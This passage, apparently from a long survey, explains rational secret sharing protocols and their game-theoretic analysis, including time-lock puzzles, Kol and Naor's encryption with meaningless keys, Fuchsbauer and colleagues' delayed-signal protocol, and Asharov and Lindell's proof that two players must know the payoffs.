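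The delay has to hold back the fastest player without being too long for the others. De and Pal use decryption that requires many reads from memory, because computers differ less in memory speed than in processor speed. Knapp and Quaglia, in *Fair and Sound Secret Sharing from Homomorphic Time-Lock Puzzles*, object that fast memory is expensive, and instead use puzzles that take a certain amount of processor time. Players can combine several of these puzzles and solve only the result, which reduces the work. Knapp and Quaglia consider differences in processor speed unimportant under reasonable assumptions, but a player with an unexpectedly fast machine could still read a share before the deadline.

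### Two flaws in De and Pal's protocol

A more basic problem with De and Pal's lists is that their length reveals the maximum length of the game to both players, which Kol and Naor had warned against. The dealer draws r and d from the same geometric distribution, and each player's list contains r real entries followed by d fake ones, so both lists have r + d entries.

Suppose the lists have eight entries. De and Pal do not allow r to be 1, and there is at least one fake entry, so r is equally likely to be any number from 2 to 7. Player 2 speaks second and plans to cooperate through round 6, then stay silent in round 7. If r is 6 or less, which has probability 5/6, both players learn the secret. If r is 7, player 2 receives the last part it needs but player 1 does not. The plan's expected payoff is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 4 = 1.5, compared with 1 for cooperating.

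Player 2 can do even better by using the checking share as an ordinary share. In the example with r = 2, a player with the value 10 at x = 1 and the checking share 5 at x = 3 already has two points on the line, enough to calculate the secret after one round. De and Pal reply that a player who does this can no longer check the result. But with eight entries, player 2 can stay silent in round 6 and then test the six shares it has. If they fail the test, r must be 7, and player 2 can use the checking share as the seventh point. Player 2 therefore learns the secret alone whenever r is 6 or 7, and its expected payoff rises to 4/6 × 1 + 2/6 × 4 = 2.

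De and Pal miss this because their proof calculates the chance of a successful cheat as if players did not know the length of their lists. Reducing β makes the lists longer and the average gain smaller, but some gain remains for lists of any length. The dealer cannot fix this by shortening one list, as Kol and Naor do, because each player needs the other's part of every real share. The checking share protects players from false secrets for any Uf, but the protocol as published is not an equilibrium.

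Even without these flaws, the protocol would fail if a player could recognise the secret by some other means, such as trying it as a password. De and Pal acknowledge that such a player could use the checking share to recover the secret one round early, confirm it and quit before its partner had enough shares.

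## Cryptographic protocols and the problem of a very distant last round

De and Pal's protocol fails because both players can work out from its lists how long the game can last. Kol and Naor argue that encryption creates a similar limit, set by the time needed to break the encryption. No real game would last that long, but players could in principle reason backward from that limit to the first round. Kol and Naor designed a cryptographic protocol without this limit. Fuchsbauer and colleagues accepted the limit and obtained a much simpler protocol.

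### Trying one key per iteration

In the version of Gordon and Katz's decoy protocol without an online dealer, the players enter their original shares into a secure computation in every iteration. If the computation relies on encryption, a player who can break the encryption can find the secret from the messages of iteration 1 alone.

Kol and Naor imagine a player who sends the right messages but also saves the messages from iteration 1 and tries one possible key on them in each later iteration. Nobody else can notice this. If there are K possible keys, the player has the right one by iteration K. It then knows the secret and has no reason to continue.

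In iteration K − 1, the players can therefore no longer punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later. Suppose the secret appears in each iteration with probability β = 0.1. With the example payoffs, withholding a share gives a player a one-in-ten chance of getting 4 instead of 1. Normally the risk is too great, because a player who withholds and fails loses the payoff of 1 from later iterations. But if nobody will cooperate in those iterations, withholding raises the expected payoff by 0.3. The players therefore withhold in iteration K − 1, then in K − 2, and so on back to the first.

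A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a million iterations per second would take about 10²⁵ years. With β = 0.1, the chance of reaching even the millionth iteration is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰. Kol and Naor reply that a problem in a round that is almost never reached still matters, because backward induction carries it back to round 1.

### Empty promises and empty threats

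Kol and Naor exclude such protocols by requiring an everlasting equilibrium, meaning that the protocol must still be an equilibrium after any history it can produce. Every exact Nash equilibrium qualifies, because if a player could gain by deviating after a history that occurs with positive probability, the player could plan that deviation from the start, and the protocol would not be an equilibrium. An ε-Nash equilibrium may not qualify, because a situation that makes cheating very profitable can be so unlikely that planning to cheat in it raises a player's expected payoff by at most ε.

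Subgame perfection is stricter, since it also covers histories that never occur if everyone follows the protocol. Katz gives the example of a seller who announces a price before a buyer decides whether to buy. At the high price, a sale is worth 10 to the seller and 1 to the buyer. At the low price, it is worth 5 to the seller and 6 to the buyer. Without a sale, both get 0. If the buyer threatens to refuse the high price, the seller does best to announce the low one. This Nash equilibrium is everlasting because the seller never announces the high price. But it is not subgame perfect, since a buyer who faced the high price would do better to pay it.

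An everlasting equilibrium can depend on empty threats but not on empty promises, such as a promise to cooperate in a round that everyone knows is the last.

Subgame perfection is hard to apply to players with limited computing power. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) points out that playing optimally after every history would require breaking the encryption. Asking only for the best play within a player's computing limits doesn't help, because for any particular history, some short program already contains the answer. For example, factoring large numbers is hard in general, but a program with "83 × 97" written into it can factor 8,051 immediately.

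For cryptographic protocols, Kol and Naor therefore use a weaker requirement. The protocol must remain an approximate equilibrium at the start of every iteration it can reach, whatever private calculations the other players have made. This need not hold in the middle of an iteration, when a lucky player may just have broken a key. Kol and Naor do not consider this requirement enough to make a protocol sound. The one-round 2-out-of-3 exchange also meets it, because it has no later iterations to check.

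### Encryption that sometimes destroys the message

In Kol and Naor's solution, the messages from earlier iterations contain no information about the secret, even for someone with unlimited computing power. They use an encryption scheme with two kinds of public key, called meaningful and meaningless. The holder of the matching private key can decrypt a message encrypted with a meaningful key, but encrypting with a meaningless key destroys the message. Telling the two kinds apart is easy with the private key and, by assumption, infeasible without it.

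One way to build such a scheme is to modify Goldwasser and Micali's encryption method. The public key consists of two numbers, N and x, where N is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random y and sends y² modulo N for a 0 or y²x modulo N for a 1. Anyone who knows the primes can tell whether the result is a square modulo N. If x is not a square, y²x isn't either, so a square means 0 and a non-square means 1. If x is a square, both results are squares and the bit is lost.

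With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and y = 3, the two kinds of key give:

| Bit | x = 6 (meaningful) | x = 15 (meaningless) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, a square | 9, a square |
| 1 | 54, not a square | 58, a square |

The number 15 is a square because 13² = 169, which is 15 modulo 77. A sender who encrypted a 0 with y = 39 would also get 58, so even someone who knows the primes cannot tell whether 58 encrypts a 0 or a 1. Real keys use primes large enough that nobody is expected to find them from N.

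### The protocol with simultaneous broadcast

The dealer can use any method of m-out-of-n sharing. It adds tags that let the players check one another's shares, and then leaves. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The players run a secure computation that picks a random seed and uses it to generate a public and a private key. The public key is meaningful with probability β. Everyone sees the public key, and each player receives one piece of the seed. The computation also publishes a commitment to each piece, which prevents players from lying about it later.
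2. Each player encrypts its share and tag with the public key and broadcasts the result.
3. The players enter their pieces of the seed into another secure computation, which rebuilds the private key. If the public key is meaningful, the computation decrypts the shares and checks them. The players continue only if it finds nothing wrong.
4. The players broadcast their pieces of the seed simultaneously, so everyone can rebuild the private key. If the public key was meaningful, they decrypt the shares and recover the secret. If not, they start a new iteration.

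Neither secure computation takes the original shares as inputs. The players use their shares only in step 2, and in every iteration before the last they encrypt the shares with meaningless keys. A player who spends years breaking the key from iteration 1 learns nothing new, because everyone already knew that key was meaningless.

A player might gain by cheating only in step 4. A player who withholds its piece of the seed there learns the secret alone with probability β. This is the same gamble as with decoys, so the players need about 1/β iterations on average. A coalition of up to m − 1 players faces the same odds because, even together, its members cannot recognise a meaningful key. But Kol and Naor's list protocol fails if two players compare their lists.

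The shares can have a fixed length because Kol and Naor's impossibility proof covers only exact equilibria. A player with unlimited computing power could recognise a meaningful key as soon as it appeared and decrypt the shares before step 4. The protocol is an approximate equilibrium only for players who can't do this.

Kol and Naor lengthen the keys as the game goes on so that the protocol remains an equilibrium for any number of iterations. The encryption must also resist attackers who have prepared for a particular key length. Like the dealerless decoy protocol, this one is slow, since every iteration requires two secure computations. Kol and Naor give no general guarantee that the protocol remains secure when combined with others.

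The protocol also extends to computing any function of the players' private inputs. The players encrypt scrambled versions of their inputs, so that the last iteration reveals the result but not the inputs. As before, they must be willing to enter their true inputs.

### The protocol for players who speak in turn

If the players speak in turn, the last one to reveal a piece of the seed learns whether the key is meaningful before deciding whether to speak. Kol and Naor solve this by designing the protocol so that staying silent at that point reveals the secret to the other players.

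Suppose the secret is 7 and could be any number from 1 to 10. In each iteration, the players generate ten public keys, at most one of which is meaningful, and encrypt their shares with all ten. The secure computation in step 3 now also sets the order of the keys. If all of them are meaningless, the order is random. If one is meaningful, it goes in seventh place, because the secret is 7.

The players then reveal the seeds one key at a time. At the seventh key, player 1 reveals its piece first, and player 2 finds that the key is meaningful. Player 2 now knows the secret but cannot hide it from player 1 by staying silent, because player 1 knows that silence at the seventh key means the secret is 7.

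The number of turns grows in proportion to the number of possible secrets. With ten possible secrets, two players and β = 0.1, revealing the seeds takes about 200 turns on average. A 20-bit secret would take about 21 million turns, and a 128-bit encryption key would take far too many to be practical. The false-secret attack also works, because a player who stops sending messages at the third key leaves its partner believing that the secret is 3.

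### Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache's protocol

The protocol of Fuchsbauer and colleagues uses no secure computation and lets the players send messages in turn. The players learn which iteration was definitive only in the next one, when cheating is no longer useful.

These cryptographic protocols use verifiable random functions, which turn numbers into values that look random. With a secret key, a player can calculate the function's value for each iteration and prove that it is correct. Others can check the proof with a public key, but they cannot predict the next value. Each number has exactly one valid value and one valid proof.

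For two players, the dealer draws the definitive iteration at random, so that each iteration is definitive with probability β if no earlier one was. Each player gets two secret keys, one for values called masks and one for values called signals, as well as the other player's public keys. The dealer also gives each player two numbers:

- a share, which is the secret combined with the other player's mask for the definitive iteration
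- a signal to watch for, which is the other player's signal for the iteration after that

Suppose the secret is 7, the third iteration is definitive, and the players add and subtract modulo 11. (The real protocol combines bits by exclusive-or.) Player 2's mask for iteration 3 is 6, so player 1's share is 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Player 1's mask for iteration 3 is 5, so player 2's share is 7 + 5 = 12, which is 1. In each iteration, the players subtract the mask they receive from their share to get a candidate for the secret:

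| Iteration | Player 2's mask | Player 1's candidate | Player 1's mask | Player 2's candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

An iteration goes as follows:

1. Player 2 sends its mask and signal for this iteration, with proofs.
2. Player 1 checks the proofs. If the signal is the one it is watching for, it sends its own message for this iteration and outputs its candidate from the previous one.
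3. Otherwise, player 1 calculates a new candidate and sends its own mask and signal, with proofs. Player 2 checks them in the same way.

If a player receives nothing or an invalid proof, it outputs its candidate from the previous iteration. Each player starts with a random candidate in case the other stops in the first iteration.

In the example, both candidates become 7 in iteration 3, but neither player knows that 7 is the secret until the signals arrive in iteration 4. If player 1 leaves without replying to the signal, player 2 outputs its candidate from iteration 3, which is also 7.

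Player 1 can learn the secret alone only by leaving in iteration 3, after receiving player 2's mask. Player 2 would then output 10. But player 1 doesn't yet know that iteration 3 is definitive. Until a signal arrives, the current iteration has probability β of being definitive.

### The condition on β and the cost

Following the protocol is the best choice if

βU+ + (1 − β)Urandom < U,

where Urandom is the expected payoff from guessing the secret. With eleven equally likely secrets and the example payoffs, β must be below 0.175. If the secret is too long to guess, β only has to be below c, which is 0.25 here. This is the same limit as for decoys, but without an online dealer or simultaneous channels.

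The next table compares the expected number of messages with that for Kol and Naor's lists when two players speak in turn. It assumes a secret too long to guess, with U = 1 and U− = 0. The figures for lists also include silences, and they are higher partly because they are based on a more conservative condition.

| U+ | c | Lists, in turn | Delayed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 40 | 10 |
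| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 202 |

The shares are also much shorter. Each is as long as the secret plus a fixed multiple of the security parameter k, which sets the key length. In the list protocol, shares are expected to be roughly 1/β times as long, so they get longer as the temptation to cheat increases.

In the scheme described so far, a share hides the secret only from players with limited computing power. Fuchsbauer and colleagues fix this by having the dealer disguise each share with a random number and give that number to the other player. The players exchange these numbers before they begin. Until then, neither player alone can learn anything about the secret, even with unlimited computing power.

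The players can use a trapdoor permutation instead of verifiable random functions, because they need the values only in order. A trapdoor permutation is a function that anyone can compute forward but only the holder of a secret can reverse. In each iteration, a player takes further steps backward from a public starting point and derives its values from the results. The other players check the results by computing forward again.

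### Strictness and trembles for players with limited computing power

Strict equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be its only best response. A cryptographic protocol cannot meet this requirement, because a player can always do pointless extra calculation without affecting its payoff. Fuchsbauer and colleagues solve this by ignoring differences in behavior that the other player could not detect. In a computational strict Nash equilibrium, no efficient strategy gains more than a negligible amount over following the protocol, and any detectable deviation loses more than a negligible amount.

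Their protocol meets this standard because a player has only one valid message to send at any point. This also prevents players from hiding signals to accomplices in messages that look normal. Earlier protocols had prevented this only with physical devices such as sealed envelopes, or with unusual networks.

The second standard, based on a suggestion by Katz, is stability with respect to trembles. Here the other player follows the protocol with probability 1 − δ and may do anything with probability δ. A protocol meets the standard if, for some non-negligible δ, a player still does best by outwardly following it, though the player may privately use the other's mistakes. For example, if the other player sends its whole share, a player can calculate the secret while continuing to send the usual messages.

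With β = 0.1 and eleven secrets, leaving in the first iteration is worth at most about 0.73, compared with 1 for cooperating. If the other player trembles, leaving could be better by at most 4. Cooperating in that iteration is therefore better if δ, the probability of a tremble, is below about 6%.

### Larger groups and slower networks

For m-out-of-n sharing, the dealer uses one polynomial whose value at 0 is the secret and another whose value at 0 is 0, and masks each point with a value from the corresponding player's function. When the second polynomial gives 0, the players know that the previous iteration was definitive. If exactly m players take part, the protocol resists coalitions of up to m − 1.

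This can fail when an extra player is present. Suppose any three players can recover the secret and there are four, so players 1, 2 and 3 run the protocol while player 4 watches. If players 3 and 4 collude, they can calculate four points as soon as players 1 and 2 have spoken. The four points lie on one quadratic in the definitive iteration but almost certainly not in earlier ones, so player 3 can recognise the definitive iteration and stay silent.

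To prevent this, the dealer prepares a separate version for every group size from m to n, and the players use the one that matches the number present. These versions don't protect against colluders who hold shares but stay away. To protect against them, the dealer would need a separate version for every set of m players, or 120 versions for 3-out-of-10 sharing.

The players can send their messages privately, without a broadcast channel, because each message has only one valid form and a player therefore cannot send different valid values to different players. The messages don't depend on one another, so all the players can send theirs in the same round, and the protocol still works if some wait to hear the others first. The expected number of rounds therefore stays close to 1/β in larger groups, whereas for the list protocol with players speaking in turn it grows in proportion to the number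 of players.

In an asynchronous network, each player waits for valid messages from all the others before starting the next iteration, and stops only if it receives an invalid one. Fuchsbauer and colleagues say this answers a question open since Halpern and Teague, although it does not settle the formal conjecture about iterated deletion.

### False secrets and secrets that players can test

The false-secret attack works here too. If player 2 says nothing in iteration 1, player 1 outputs its random starting candidate. Ignoring the chance that this candidate is correct, player 2 gets Uf, so it does better by staying silent whenever Uf is greater than U. Unlike in the attack on Kol and Naor's lists, player 2 cannot choose which false secret player 1 will believe, because it does not know player 1's candidate.

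As with the lists, the players cannot output nothing when a partner stops, because player 1 could then wait for the signal in iteration 4 and leave with the secret. Fuchsbauer and colleagues avoid the problem in their main analysis by assuming that a false secret is no worse than no secret and that players gain nothing by causing one. For a designer who knows Uf, they suggest adding fake iterations, as Asharov and Lindell do, and say the shares can still have a fixed size.

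A more practical difficulty arises when players can check whether a candidate is correct. If the secret is the key to an encrypted file and player 1 has a copy of the file, player 1 can try each candidate before replying. In iteration 3, it would find that 7 opens the file and leave without replying. Kol and Naor's protocols for players who speak in turn have the same weakness. Fuchsbauer and colleagues describe it as inherent without simultaneous channels, but their own protocol withstands such tests when those channels are available.

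### Whether the distant last round matters

Kol and Naor's objection applies to Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol. Once the game has begun, a player who tries one key per iteration will eventually find the other player's secret keys and can then calculate the secret. The protocol also has an explicit last round, because its functions accept only k-bit numbers. If the dealer draws a definitive iteration beyond about 2ᵏ, it sends an error message instead.

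Fuchsbauer and colleagues defend ignoring such events on the grounds that this is standard practice in cryptography, where every guarantee allows a tiny chance of failure. Under their definition of strictness, a player who plans to cheat only from iteration k onwards still counts as following the protocol, because the game will almost certainly be over by then.

The two sides also make different assumptions about computing power. Fuchsbauer and colleagues fix each player's limit at the start, so nobody ever has time to try all the keys. Kol and Naor let the limit grow with the number of rounds, so a player who reaches round 2ᵏ has had time to try them all. Their assumption better describes a game that lasts that long. Both sides recognise that nobody can detect a player's private calculations. Kol and Naor conclude that a protocol must withstand them, while Fuchsbauer and colleagues still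 count a player who makes them as following the protocol.

Psomas and colleagues give a different argument for ignoring very rare events. They suppose that a player compares two strategies by their average results over a manageable number of plays, in which a one-in-2¹²⁸ event would almost certainly never appear. The argument holds even for an enormous payoff. A prize of 2²⁰⁰ with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ adds 2⁷² to the expected payoff, which would upset an equilibrium based on expected payoffs but not one based on the averages players can observe. However, this test also judges strategies from the start of the game, so it doesn't answer Kol and Naor's question about what players would do if they reached the distant round.

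Backward induction from that round requires players to be very sure that the others will stop cooperating. With β = 0.1 and a secret too long to guess, cooperating in an early iteration is worth 0.1 + 0.9q, where q is the probability that the others will continue to cooperate afterward. Withholding is worth 0.4, so a player cooperates if q is above one third. For the induction to reach iteration 1, players must put q below one third at every step. They can follow the argument without working through each step, but it is hard to see why anyone would be so confident about what others would do because of a round 10²⁵ years away.

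For real players, Fuchsbauer and colleagues therefore seem to have the better case. But the same reasoning weakens the objection to cutting off Kol and Naor's lists after, say, 270 iterations, because that cutoff also adds almost nothing to the expected gain from cheating. The difference is that players could reach iteration 270 and might well plan for it.

*Unconditionally Secure Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* presents a protocol that avoids breakable encryption altogether and achieves an ε-Nash equilibrium, but cannot guarantee that the players recover the secret. It guarantees only that a participant's remaining uncertainty is less than one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

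## Asharov and Lindell's proof that two players must know what cheating is worth

Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol, like the lists, the decoys and M(α), works only if the designer knows roughly what cheating is worth. When Halpern and Teague introduced M(α), they asked whether a single protocol, without a parameter like α, could work for all payoffs that fit their assumptions. Asharov and Lindell proved that no such protocol exists for two players, even with simultaneous broadcast. One does exist for three or more players with simultaneous broadcast.

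### Why the designer can't simply ask

Asharov and Lindell point out that people may not know how much they would gain from being the only one to learn a secret, and that those who do know may lie about it. For example, a player who plans to cheat in the decoy protocol has an incentive to understate the gain so that the designer sets β too high.

Asharov and Lindell call a protocol U+-independent if the same instructions are an equilibrium for every value of U+. The designer may still know U, U− and U−−. Both U+ and the expected number of rounds may grow with the security parameter k, but no faster than some fixed power of k.

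Without the limit on rounds, the players could simply use decoys with β = 2⁻⁶⁴, which would deter anyone whose U+ is less than about 18 quintillion times U. But the protocol would be useless because it would take that many iterations on average.

### Strong temptation turns a selfish player into a saboteur

The threat to stop cooperating deters selfish players but not malicious ones, who only want to break the protocol. Asharov and Lindell show that a two-player protocol that works for every value of U+, the payoff from learning the secret alone, would have to be completely fair even against malicious players, meaning that if one player learns the secret, the other does too.

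The reasoning is the same as for why a protocol that works for every Uf must be correct. If a saboteur has an attack with a more than negligible chance of making it the only one who knows the secret, a selfish player with a large enough U+ will prefer that attack to cooperating.

Two players with a completely fair protocol could also toss a coin over a network without either being able to influence the result. They would first run a secure computation that tosses the coin and gives each player a share of the result, then use the protocol to reveal the result. If one player quit before either knew the result, the other could toss its own coin. Once one player knew the result, it could not stop the other from learning it.

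But Cleve proved in 1986 that two players who speak in turn cannot toss a fair coin. Roughly, one player must get a good idea of the result before the other does, and can quit if it dislikes the likely result. The other must then settle on a result without that information, which biases the coin by more than a negligible amount. So no protocol for two players who speak in turn can work for every U+.

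This proof does not cover simultaneous broadcast, which makes coin tossing easy. Each player sends a random bit, and the coin lands heads if the bits differ. If a player sends nothing, its partner counts the silence as a 0. Staying silent gives a player no influence, because it must decide to do so before seeing the other bit. Asharov and Lindell therefore needed a second, more direct proof.

### Counting the moments when a player could stop

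The direct proof again considers each player's default output, which is what the player would output if its partner sent nothing more. Suppose the secret is random and too long to guess, and the protocol takes 10 rounds on average. At least half of all games must end within 20 rounds, or the average would exceed 10. So with probability at least one half, some player's default output becomes the secret during the first 20 rounds.

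This can first happen in 40 ways, since it could be either player in any of 20 rounds. (If both players get the secret in the same round, both ways count.) The probabilities of the 40 ways add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/80 or more.

Suppose that one is player 1 in round 7. Player 1 can then plan to do the following:

1. It follows the protocol through round 6.
2. In round 7, it sends nothing but still receives player 2's message.
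3. It outputs its default.

With probability at least 1/80, player 1's default is now the secret but player 2's default after round 6 was not. Player 2 has received nothing since round 6, so it does not learn the secret. If U+ is 100, the plan gives player 1 an expected utility of at least 1.25, compared with 1 for cooperating. Simultaneous broadcast does not prevent this, because player 1 decides before the game begins which round to stop in and does not need to see player 2's message first.

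In an equilibrium, no such plan can succeed with probability above the aborting threshold c. Each round therefore adds at most c per player, or 2c in total, to the chance that anyone knows the secret. If the expected number of rounds is E, this chance must reach at least 1/2 within 2E rounds. So 2E × 2c must be at least 1/2, and E must be at least 1/(8c).

Asharov and Lindell state a weaker bound, that the expected number of rounds exceeds 1/(8√c). The table, again with U = 1 and U−− = 0, compares both bounds with the expected length of Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol when the two players send their messages at the same time.

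| U+ | c | 1/(8√c) | 1/(8c) | Delayed signal: rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 12.5 | 1,250 | 10,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 125 | 125,000 | 1,000,001 |

In the running example, where c is 1/4, neither bound is informative, since every protocol takes at least one round. When c is one in a million, Asharov and Lindell's bound requires more than 125 rounds and the simple sum requires 125,000. The simple sum also shows that, for strongly tempted players, Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol takes only about eight times as long as the theoretical minimum.

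The weaker bound is enough to rule out U+-independence. A U+-independent protocol has the same expected length for every U+, so a large enough U+ pushes the bound above that length. For a protocol that takes 125 rounds on average, a U+ of one million is enough. If the expected length grows as k³, U+ has to grow slightly faster than 64k⁶, which the definition allows.

The proof needs a long, uniformly distributed secret so that the players start with almost no chance of knowing it. With a one-bit secret, a default guess could be right half the time before the first message, and the argument about when the players learn the secret would fail. But using a short secret doesn't remove the need to know what cheating is worth. With ten equally likely secrets, a player whose U+ is 20 would rather guess than take part, because guessing is worth at least 1.8 even if the other player guesses too.

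### One protocol for all payoffs with three or more players

With two players, both are needed to reconstruct the secret, so either can keep the other from learning it. In Gordon and Katz's decoy protocol, no single player has this power if more than m players take part. Asharov and Lindell's multiplayer protocol removes this power even when exactly m players take part, by lowering the number of shares needed in the final exchange.

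Suppose the dealer's sharing requires five players, and exactly five turn up. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. The players run a secure computation with their original shares as inputs. With a fixed probability, say one half, it splits the true secret afresh, and otherwise it splits a decoy. Any three of the five new shares are enough to recover the result.
2. All five players broadcast their new shares simultaneously.
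3. If the result is the secret, they stop. If it is a decoy, they start again, unless somebody stayed silent, in which case they stop for good.

A player who stays silent can't keep the secret from the others, who have four shares and need only three. If the iteration contains the secret, everyone learns it and the silent player gets U. If it contains a decoy, the game ends and the silent player gets U−. With the example payoffs, silence is worth 0.5 and cooperating is worth 1. U+ does not appear in this calculation, so the designer doesn't need to know it, and the players need two iterations on average whatever its value.

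Two colluders do no better, because they can't tell from their two new shares whether they are looking at a decoy, and the other three players can recover the result without them.

Three colluders can defeat the protocol because they can read the result from their own new shares, and the other two players can't recover it if the colluders stay silent. Changing the number of shares required would not help. If a five-player protocol withstood any three colluders for every U+, two people could run it with one playing three of the parts and the other playing two. They would then have a U+-independent protocol for two players, which is impossible.

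In general, the protocol withstands coalitions of fewer than m/2 players, and no U+-independent protocol can do better. When m = 2, this means that no U+-independent protocol can withstand even one cheating player.

Abraham and colleagues had already given payoff-independent protocols for thresholds of up to about a third of the group, but those require many more than m players to be present. Asharov and Lindell had a weaker result in the 2009 conference version of their paper, where they assumed that players didn't care whether all or only almost all of their rivals learned the secret. They dropped this assumption in the journal version.

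The result is less surprising if the protocol only has to be a Nash equilibrium. Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, call it trivial to construct one for three or more players. The three-round protocol in which players pass their shares around a circle is an equilibrium whatever U+ is, but it does not survive iterated deletion because players lose nothing by staying silent in the last round. In Asharov and Lindell's protocol, players do lose by staying silent, and groups of five or more are protected against coalitions.

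As in other decoy protocols, the deterrent against silence depends on simultaneous broadcast. If the five players spoke in turn, the third would already have three new shares, counting its own, and could check whether the result was a decoy before speaking. If the last three players all stayed silent when the result was the secret, the first two would never learn it.

### What two players can do when they know the payoffs

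Asharov and Lindell's theorem does not rule out two-player protocols designed for particular payoffs. Groce and Katz study what such protocols can achieve when two players want to compute a function of their private inputs, with secret sharing as a special case. They begin with an example by Asharov, Canetti and Hazay, in which each player has a random bit and wants to know the exclusive-or of the two bits. A player gets 1 if only its own answer is right, −1 if only the other player's is, and 0 otherwise. Asharov, Canetti and Hazay had proved that no fair protocol for these payoffs gives the right answer more than half the time.

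Groce and Katz found that the players in this example have no reason to run a protocol in the first place. If both simply guess, each has an expected payoff of

¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = 0,

which is also what they get by cooperating. Even a trusted mediator could not give them a reason to take part.

Suppose instead that each player gets 1/2 when both answers are right. Guessing is now worth 1/8 and using a mediator 1/2. Groce and Katz prove that whenever players do strictly better by giving a mediator their true inputs, they can compute the function without one, even if they speak in turn.

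Their protocol hides the right answer among random guesses:

1. The players run a secure computation that picks a definitive iteration, using a fixed probability p for each iteration. It prepares a value for each player in every iteration. Before the definitive iteration, these values are random guesses that depend only on the player's own input. From then on, they are the right answer.
2. The computation splits every value between the two players, so neither can read its own values without the other's help.
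3. In each iteration, player 2 sends what player 1 needs to read its next value, and player 1 then does the same for player 2.
4. A player whose partner quits outputs the last value it has read, or a guess if it has not read any.

Player 2 can't gain by quitting, because player 1 always reads the right answer first. Player 1 can gain only by quitting in the definitive iteration, which it can't recognise with certainty. Quitting does not pay as long as

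p < q(U − G) / (U+ − G),

where G is the most that player 1 could expect from refusing to use a mediator, and q is the smallest probability that its random guesses give to any possible answer.

The factor q is there because an answer that the guesses rarely produce would reveal the definitive iteration. If the guesses never produced a 7, for example, a player who read a 7 would know it was the right answer. Groce and Katz therefore adjust the guesses so that every possible answer comes up sometimes.

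In the exclusive-or example, q is 1/2, U is 1/2, U+ is 1 and G is 1/8, so p must be below 3/14, or about 0.21. This bound is stricter than necessary, because a right answer looks just like a guess here and player 2's last guess is right half the time even when player 1 quits at the best moment. Quitting in the definitive iteration is therefore worth 0.75 rather than 1, and any p below 0.6 would deter it.

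The players always run the same number of iterations and never find out which one was definitive. With p = 0.2 and 100 iterations, the chance that the right answer never appears is about 2 in 10 billion. But in the last iteration, player 1 loses nothing by staying silent after reading its value, and gains if the right answer first appeared in that iteration. The protocol is therefore an approximate equilibrium with a known last round, which doesn't meet Kol and Naor's standard of an everlasting equilibrium.

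A saboteur who quits in the first iteration learns the right answer before player 2 with probability p, so the protocol is not completely fair and does not contradict Cleve's theorem. The payoffs matter because they determine how low p must be to deter a selfish player, but p cannot be negligible if the players are to finish in a reasonable time.

Groce and Katz also handle players who lie about their inputs or send false messages. They add tags to the messages and also require that a player would lose by lying to a mediator. Their model assumes that a player never prefers both players getting wrong answers to both getting right ones, so it does not cover players with a large Uf.

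They conjecture that their condition is close to necessary. They expect a fair protocol to exist in this more demanding setting only if the players would strictly prefer to be honest with a mediator, or if the function is one of the few that two players can compute with complete fairness.

### Finding the payoffs in what the secret unlocks

A designer may be able to work out the aborting threshold from what the secret unlocks, without asking the players. In Desmedt and Slinko's buried-treasure example, the heirs who learn the location divide the fortune equally. If m heirs take part and the map requires all their shares, each gets 1/m of the fortune by cooperating, while an heir who successfully cheats alone gets all of it. The threshold c is therefore 1/m, whatever the treasure is worth. With two heirs, the decoy protocol works with any β below 1/2.

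This assumes that the heirs care only about money and value every part of the treasure equally. An heir with a large debt to repay might have much more use for the whole treasure than for half of it, and c would then be lower.

For other secrets, nobody gains by being the only one to know. A company can split a signing key among several executives so that none of them can sign in its name alone. The key is a meaningless string of bits. The executives want to use it without ever putting it together, and none of them gains by signing last. Decrypting a message is different, because its contents may be worth more to someone who is the only one to have read them. Desmedt and Slinko conclude that Halpern and Teague's problem returns in that case unless a trusted party combines the executives' contributions.

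In the model behind Desmedt and Slinko's council example, some people may gain more than others when the group uses the secret, but everyone who helps gives up the same amount. If nobody is indifferent between helping and not helping, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody helps, which is an equilibrium unless someone could use the secret alone and would gain by it. In the other, the helpers form a group that needs every member to use the secret, and each of them gains more than they give up. The designer needs to know only whether each person's gain exceeds what they give up, not by how much.

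The difficulty is now deciding who should help. In the example with three council members, any pair can unlock the funds, but each member would rather be the one left out. Suppose they can't agree on a pair, and each decides at random whether to help. In one equilibrium, each helps about 89% of the time, and the funds stay locked in about 3.5% of cases.

Desmedt and Slinko add that the purpose of sharing a secret may be to let people refuse to help. They say that launching a nuclear missile in the Soviet Union required two of the three top officials to activate their nuclear suitcases. An official who thinks a launch would be a disaster should refuse, and a protocol that gave every official a reason to cooperate would remove that safeguard.

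## Protocols that add honest players, a trusted device or a deposit

Most impossibility proofs for rational secret sharing assume that every player is selfish, that the players get no outside help recovering the secret, and that payoffs depend only on who learns it. Some protocols relax one of these assumptions by adding a few honest players, a device that opens envelopes in public, or deposits that players lose if they withhold their shares.

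### A few honest players among many selfish ones

Ong, Parkes and colleagues (2009), in *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority*, assume that a few players follow their instructions even when it is not in their interest. These players may be altruistic, or too lazy to change the software they were given. The players speak in turn on an ordinary broadcast channel:

1. The first m − 1 players broadcast their shares.
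2. If all those shares are valid, the remaining n − m + 1 players broadcast theirs. Otherwise they stay silent.

Suppose any 51 of 100 players can recover the secret. Once players 1 to 50 have broadcast their shares, each remaining player can add its own share and learn the secret. A selfish player then has no reason to broadcast, but an honest one does so anyway, which gives everyone the 51 shares they need.

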